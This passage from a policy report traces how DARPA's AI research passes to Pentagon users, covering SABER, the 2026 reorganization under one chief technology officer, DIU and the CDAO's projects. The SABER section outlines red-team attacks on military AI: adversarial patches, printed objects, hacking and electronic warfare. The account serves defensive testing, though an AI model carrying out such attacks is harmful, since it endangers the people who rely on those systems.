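These figures are indirect evidence about JATIC, which belongs to a different division, Assessment and Assurance, and has contractors do much of its engineering. JATIC could probably keep releasing software with a small government staff, but it is harder to rely on contractors to help hundreds of programs use that software or to tell a program manager that a model has failed.

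### SABER and the next handover

DARPA has tried to make transitions depend less on individual program managers. At an event for contractors, a DARPA official said that a manager with a promising result has to persuade the users, the buyers and the people who control the money, and that only one or two programs could be expected to complete the process. Managers also leave after a few years. DARPA has therefore set up a team to help them and a Transition Council that can give more money to programs whose technology already works. The official also counted purely commercial use as transition.

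SABER is DARPA's current program on attacks against military AI. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), points to a gap in the kind of earlier research GARD supported. Most studies gave the attacker the model's parameters and full control of its input, but a real enemy would rarely have either. The published results may therefore exaggerate the danger on a battlefield, where weather, glare and a moving camera can stop an adversarial patch from working. A year after the GARD handover, DARPA wrote that the Pentagon still had no well-developed way to test deployed AI systems against such attacks.

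SABER is meant to fill that gap with a red team, experts who act as the enemy. They will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle and then to make drones fail their missions, using printed objects, hacking and electronic warfare as well as doctored images. Each exercise lasts nine months. DARPA will score the team on how well its attacks work and how much time and money they take.

DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that SABER would assess vulnerabilities but not develop defenses, although the red team would share what it learned with the people running the vehicles and drones. One of the main products will be a toolkit for testing AI after the program ends. A government team, which may include national laboratories and federally funded research centers, will use the toolkit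 in the exercises and compile the lessons "in support of technology transition". DARPA did not name a recipient when it described the team's work.

The choice of recipient may matter more for SABER than it did for GARD. SABER is classified up to Secret, and DARPA must approve anything its researchers publish, so the contractors cannot count on open-source release to keep the work in use. One natural user would be DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing of weapons, which described GARD's tools on its website in 2022. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 126 civilian posts to 30, and its staffing has only partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. There is still time to find a user before the research ends, since DARPA awarded BAE Systems a SABER contract as recently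 as February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026).

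## The 2026 reorganization under one chief technology officer

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had taken over GARD's tools, under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office had previously reported directly to Feinberg. Michael already oversaw DARPA, so DARPA and the Pentagon's central AI office now reported to the same under secretary for the first time. Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to write a new AI strategy, three months to propose changes to the CDAO's charter, and 120 days to recommend a future for Advana and the Maven Smart System, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025).

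Several people who had worked on AI at the Pentagon objected. Plumb, who had led the CDAO, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that the move would make AI look like a research project when the real problem was getting working tools into wide use. They expected the CDAO's products and policies to get stuck in the ordinary administrative and budget process. They cited the office's work on linking sensors, weapons and commanders as an example of what it could do with more freedom. That work reached a first usable version in 18 months and was deployed worldwide six months later. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that the message to the force was "This isn't a priority."

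Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, gave the opposite account in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had made AI more prominent, and that the office could concentrate on delivering software now that it no longer had to run its own business staff.

Mapes had an interest in defending the change, as Plumb had in defending the old arrangement. But the slowdown that Plumb and Horowitz feared is hard to see. Four months after the move, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. *Science and Technology Posture* (Michael, 2026), a statement to a House subcommittee, reports that the platform had more than 1.4 million users by May 2026. Use of the Maven Smart System also grew quickly. By then Hegseth was pushing hard for AI and the military was using it in a war, so the reporting line may have made little difference.

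### The memo of January 9, 2026

In the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), Hegseth extended the change to the rest of the Pentagon's technology offices. He made Michael the only chief technology officer (CTO) and grouped six organizations under him. Hegseth blamed their overlapping work on a "linear model" that moves projects through fixed stages "as if technology matured on a predictable conveyor belt". Highnam's 2019 plan for a handover from DARPA to JAIC was a version of that model.

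Hegseth instead sorted the work by what it delivers: new technology, products, or new ways of fighting.

| Organization | Task under the 2026 memo |
|---|---|
| DARPA | Technology that only the US military has |
| DIU | Commercial products |
| Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) | New ways of fighting, using existing systems and near-term technology |
| CDAO | AI and data for all three kinds of work |
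| Test Resource Management Center | Test ranges and test technology |
| Office of Strategic Capital | Private investment in critical technologies |

AI does not fit easily into DARPA's row, because Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to keep funding defense-unique technology "where no scaled market exists", and AI has an enormous market. On a strict reading, DARPA would concentrate on problems that companies have little reason to work on, such as SABER's attacks on military vehicles, and leave general methods to industry. AI Next had covered much more. Hegseth also wanted much of this technology protected or classified, whereas GARD's tools spread partly because DARPA published them. But he left basic research open, so DARPA's university work may change less.

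The memo does not change the numbered budget activities, so a DARPA result still needs a customer with money for the later ones. Starting with the fiscal 2028 budget, however, Hegseth requires each official in charge of a group of related weapons programs to set aside money for adding new capabilities quickly. That could help DARPA more than anything else in the memo, because the money would already be there when a research result was ready. But Hegseth set no minimum amount, and fiscal 2028 does not begin until October 2027.

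The linear model is also hard to avoid, because a technology has to be invented before anyone can buy it. Four months after the memo, Michael promised the House that a breakthrough would have a rapid path "from idea to prototype and then to full-scale delivery".

### The CTO Action Group and the yearly reviews

Hegseth abolished three committees on innovation and replaced them with a CTO Action Group, which Michael chairs. The group uses standard dashboards to track projects and is supposed to spend its time on the ones in trouble. Every quarter it reviews the services' progress, and Michael sends the Deputy Secretary a summary that includes opportunities for transition and obstacles that need a decision.

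Michael can now settle a dispute between DARPA and the central AI office over who should pay for a transition. In 2019, such a dispute would have gone to the secretary or the deputy secretary. Michael has much less power over the services, where most new technology ends up. Hegseth acknowledged this in the memo, writing that "program offices own the last mile".

Michael must also review the strategy and projects of all six organizations every year, to check that each one "earns its place through demonstrated impact on warfighting advantage". That standard is harder for DARPA to meet than for DIU, because DARPA's research may take a decade to reach a weapon. Hegseth allowed for this by promising to sustain long efforts when the likely result justified them.

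The first reviews were due by July 8, 2026. News that DIU was reorganizing came out two days before the deadline, but DefenseScoop's *DIU reshaping its tech priorities and portfolio teams under new leadership* attributes the change to DIU's new director, Owen West, and does not mention a review. The article is therefore poor evidence of what Michael's reviews found.

### DIU's direct line to the Secretary

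Hegseth could not put DIU fully under Michael. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains that Congress, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, ordered DIU's director to "report directly to the Secretary without intervening authority". Senior officials had reportedly complained that DIU lost influence when it reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in 2019.

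The memo gives Michael supervision of DIU's administration, resources and strategy, subject to the director's legal rights. SCO has a similar legal reporting line to the Deputy Secretary. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* predicted that neither office would gain much from bypassing Michael, because Hegseth and Feinberg were unlikely to be sympathetic.

At first the two lines hardly conflicted, because Michael was also DIU's acting director until West took over that spring (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026). In October 2026 West went on leave, and Travis Metz became acting director. An unnamed official said that DIU's place in the organization had not changed and that Metz reported directly to Hegseth (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*). This is only one source's account, but it matches the law.

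DIU had become much narrower by then. Michael complained in December 2025 that it had been running as many as 133 projects at once, more than the services could absorb. West cut its seven technology areas to three:

- drones and autonomous warfare;
- "kill webs", the networks of satellites, sensors and command systems used to find and strike targets;
- "10x" technologies, which promise a very large improvement in price, speed or capability.

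AI had been one of the seven areas. West said in DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military's 'cost per kill'* (2026) that AI would now be part of all of DIU's work, and the unit still plans some special AI projects. But in an earlier memo that DefenseScoop quoted, he told staff that DIU would not keep "quality science projects on life support" without a four-star sponsor. The route Turek described, from DARPA research through a commercial product to DIU, is still open, but it is probably harder for AI software that has little to do with drones or targeting.

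The Pentagon's leaders also moved drones outside the CTO's group. On July 1, 2026, they put all unmanned and autonomous systems under a new manager who would report to the Deputy Secretary, according to Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). West left DIU to run that office, but Vincent's source said he would report directly to Hegseth. To get drones fast, the leaders gave the new office the kind of direct reporting line they had taken away from the CDAO. This supports Shanahan's view that reporting lines signal priorities, even though the CDAO's work did not visibly suffer.

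### Michael's case for buying AI

Michael called the Pentagon's early attempts to build its own AI a "dead end" in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Consolidates DIU, CDAO Under R&E to Streamline Innovation*. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already invested hundreds of billions of dollars, and he saw no sense in repeating their work. He also said many good engineers had left the CDAO because their projects were not reaching users.

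Stanley (2026), the CDAO's chief, said in *Science and Technology Posture Hearing* that private spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion in 2025. Hegseth also set a goal of putting the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release, in the AI strategy issued alongside the innovation memo (Department of War, 2026). The Pentagon could hardly match that pace with its own models.

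For general-purpose language models, Michael's case is strong. Nine people at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a large operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Such orders had previously taken six to nine months. Michael did not say how good the order was. He reported that users entered more than 65 million prompts in the platform's first five months. That is about 46 per user, so many people had probably only tried it out.

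The argument is weaker for military problems that companies have not worked on, as Shanahan acknowledged in 2019. Stanley told the House that the Pentagon was planning data centers of more than 100 megawatts to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. Companies may do that training, but the Pentagon would still be doing much more than buying a finished product.

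Buying quickly also makes independent testing more important, since a company has less reason than DARPA to study how an enemy might fool its model. But Hegseth counted testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to AI and set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not fixed by law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The testing tools the CDAO got from GARD are of little use if program managers can skip the tests.

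### The pace-setting projects

The AI strategy gave the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects". Each had one leader and required monthly progress reports to Michael and the Deputy Secretary. Users were to demonstrate the first results within six months.

- Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting with AI, including drone swarms.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles. The CDAO launched it with Indo-Pacific Command and planned its first targeting agents within a year.
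- Ender's Foundry builds simulations for testing tactics and the way people work with machines.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant applies AI to deterrence, but the Pentagon has said little about how.
- GenAI.mil offers commercial models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for office work.

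Stanley said the CDAO had launched all seven by May 2026. He presented them as a return to the way Maven had worked, because he thought programs of record were built for scale but not for speed.

DARPA has a documented part in only one of the seven projects. Stanley told the House that Ender's Foundry draws on data from live exercises in partnership with DARPA. Exercise data can make a simulation more realistic, but supplying it differs from handing over a finished research result, as DARPA did with GARD. Hegseth did not mention DARPA in the AI strategy. Michael gave the House three examples of DARPA's recent work: a contest in battlefield medicine, another for drones that can lift several times their own weight, and RACER, a program on driverless vehicles. RACER depends heavily on AI, but he did not link it to any of the seven.

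Some of the projects may still include DARPA software, since any of them could use the CDAO's testing tools from GARD. DARPA is unlikely to have a larger role, though, because teams that must show results in six months will look first for something that already works.

### Blurred lines

Two of the three witnesses from the 2019 hearing disagreed about the consolidation. Michael Brown, DIU's former director, welcomed it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, saying the Pentagon had let "1,000 flowers bloom" and the result had become confusing. Shanahan also liked the reasons for combining the offices, but told Breaking Defense that he saw a "blurring of lines" between the CTO and DIU, SCO and the CDAO, and predicted friction. He asked where a company with a good idea was now supposed to go. Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at JAIC,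 agreed with him and looked forward to the day "we stop writing org charts and start writing code".

Hegseth's memo partly answers Shanahan's question. A new Mission Engineering and Integration Activity tells companies what problems the military has, and DIU looks for products they already make. But the CDAO soon issued its own call for proposals for Swarm Forge, which gave companies at least a third place to apply.

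Drone swarms are a good test of whether the offices' responsibilities are clearly divided, and so far Shanahan seems to have been right. SCO is responsible for new ways of fighting, yet Hegseth described Swarm Forge, a CDAO project, as a search for "novel ways of fighting". DIU has made drones one of its three areas. *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (West, 2026) reports that DIU also started a $100 million prize in 2025 for systems that coordinate autonomous vehicles. The new manager for unmanned systems oversees the whole subject. The offices do work together, and the CDAO tests Swarm Forge with the team that runs DIU's drone purchases. Still, a DARPA manager with a better method for controlling swarms would have at least four possible customers and no obvious first choice.

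Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, raised a different worry. He compared AI to electricity and wanted the Pentagon to build programs that use AI rather than separate AI programs, while the CDAO concentrated on data. Hegseth moved partly in that direction by splitting Advana and creating a War Data Platform for military operations. The pace-setting projects also partly fit Clark's approach, since several of them put AI into existing work, but the CDAO still runs them as AI projects.

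### Budgets

The Pentagon's public figures do not allow a fair comparison of what each organization now spends on AI. West told DefenseScoop in July 2026 that DIU had "a healthy billion-dollar budget". That figure covers the whole unit, including its work on drones and space, with no separate amount for AI. In House testimony, West also mentioned $1.1 billion over 18 months for buying cheap attack drones, but did not say whether any of it was part of DIU's own budget.

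The figures for the other two organizations are older and narrower. The CDAO figure is from fiscal 2024 and covers only the technology directorate, which has since closed. The DARPA figure covers only the major AI programs in the fiscal 2020 request, which included about one and a half times as much for DARPA as for JAIC. Since then the Pentagon has spent heavily on commercial AI and on Maven, which suggests that the balance of spending has shifted toward fielding, but the published amounts aren't comparable enough to show by how much.

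### The Super Intelligence Office

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean hypothetical systems that exceed human ability, but as Vincent pointed out, the order did not mark any such advance. It also did not change existing AI regulations.

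The office got a new name, logo and web address. Its programs, requests for proposals and partnerships continued, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley remained in charge, and the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform were still among the office's main products. The Pentagon announced no change to the office's place under the CTO.
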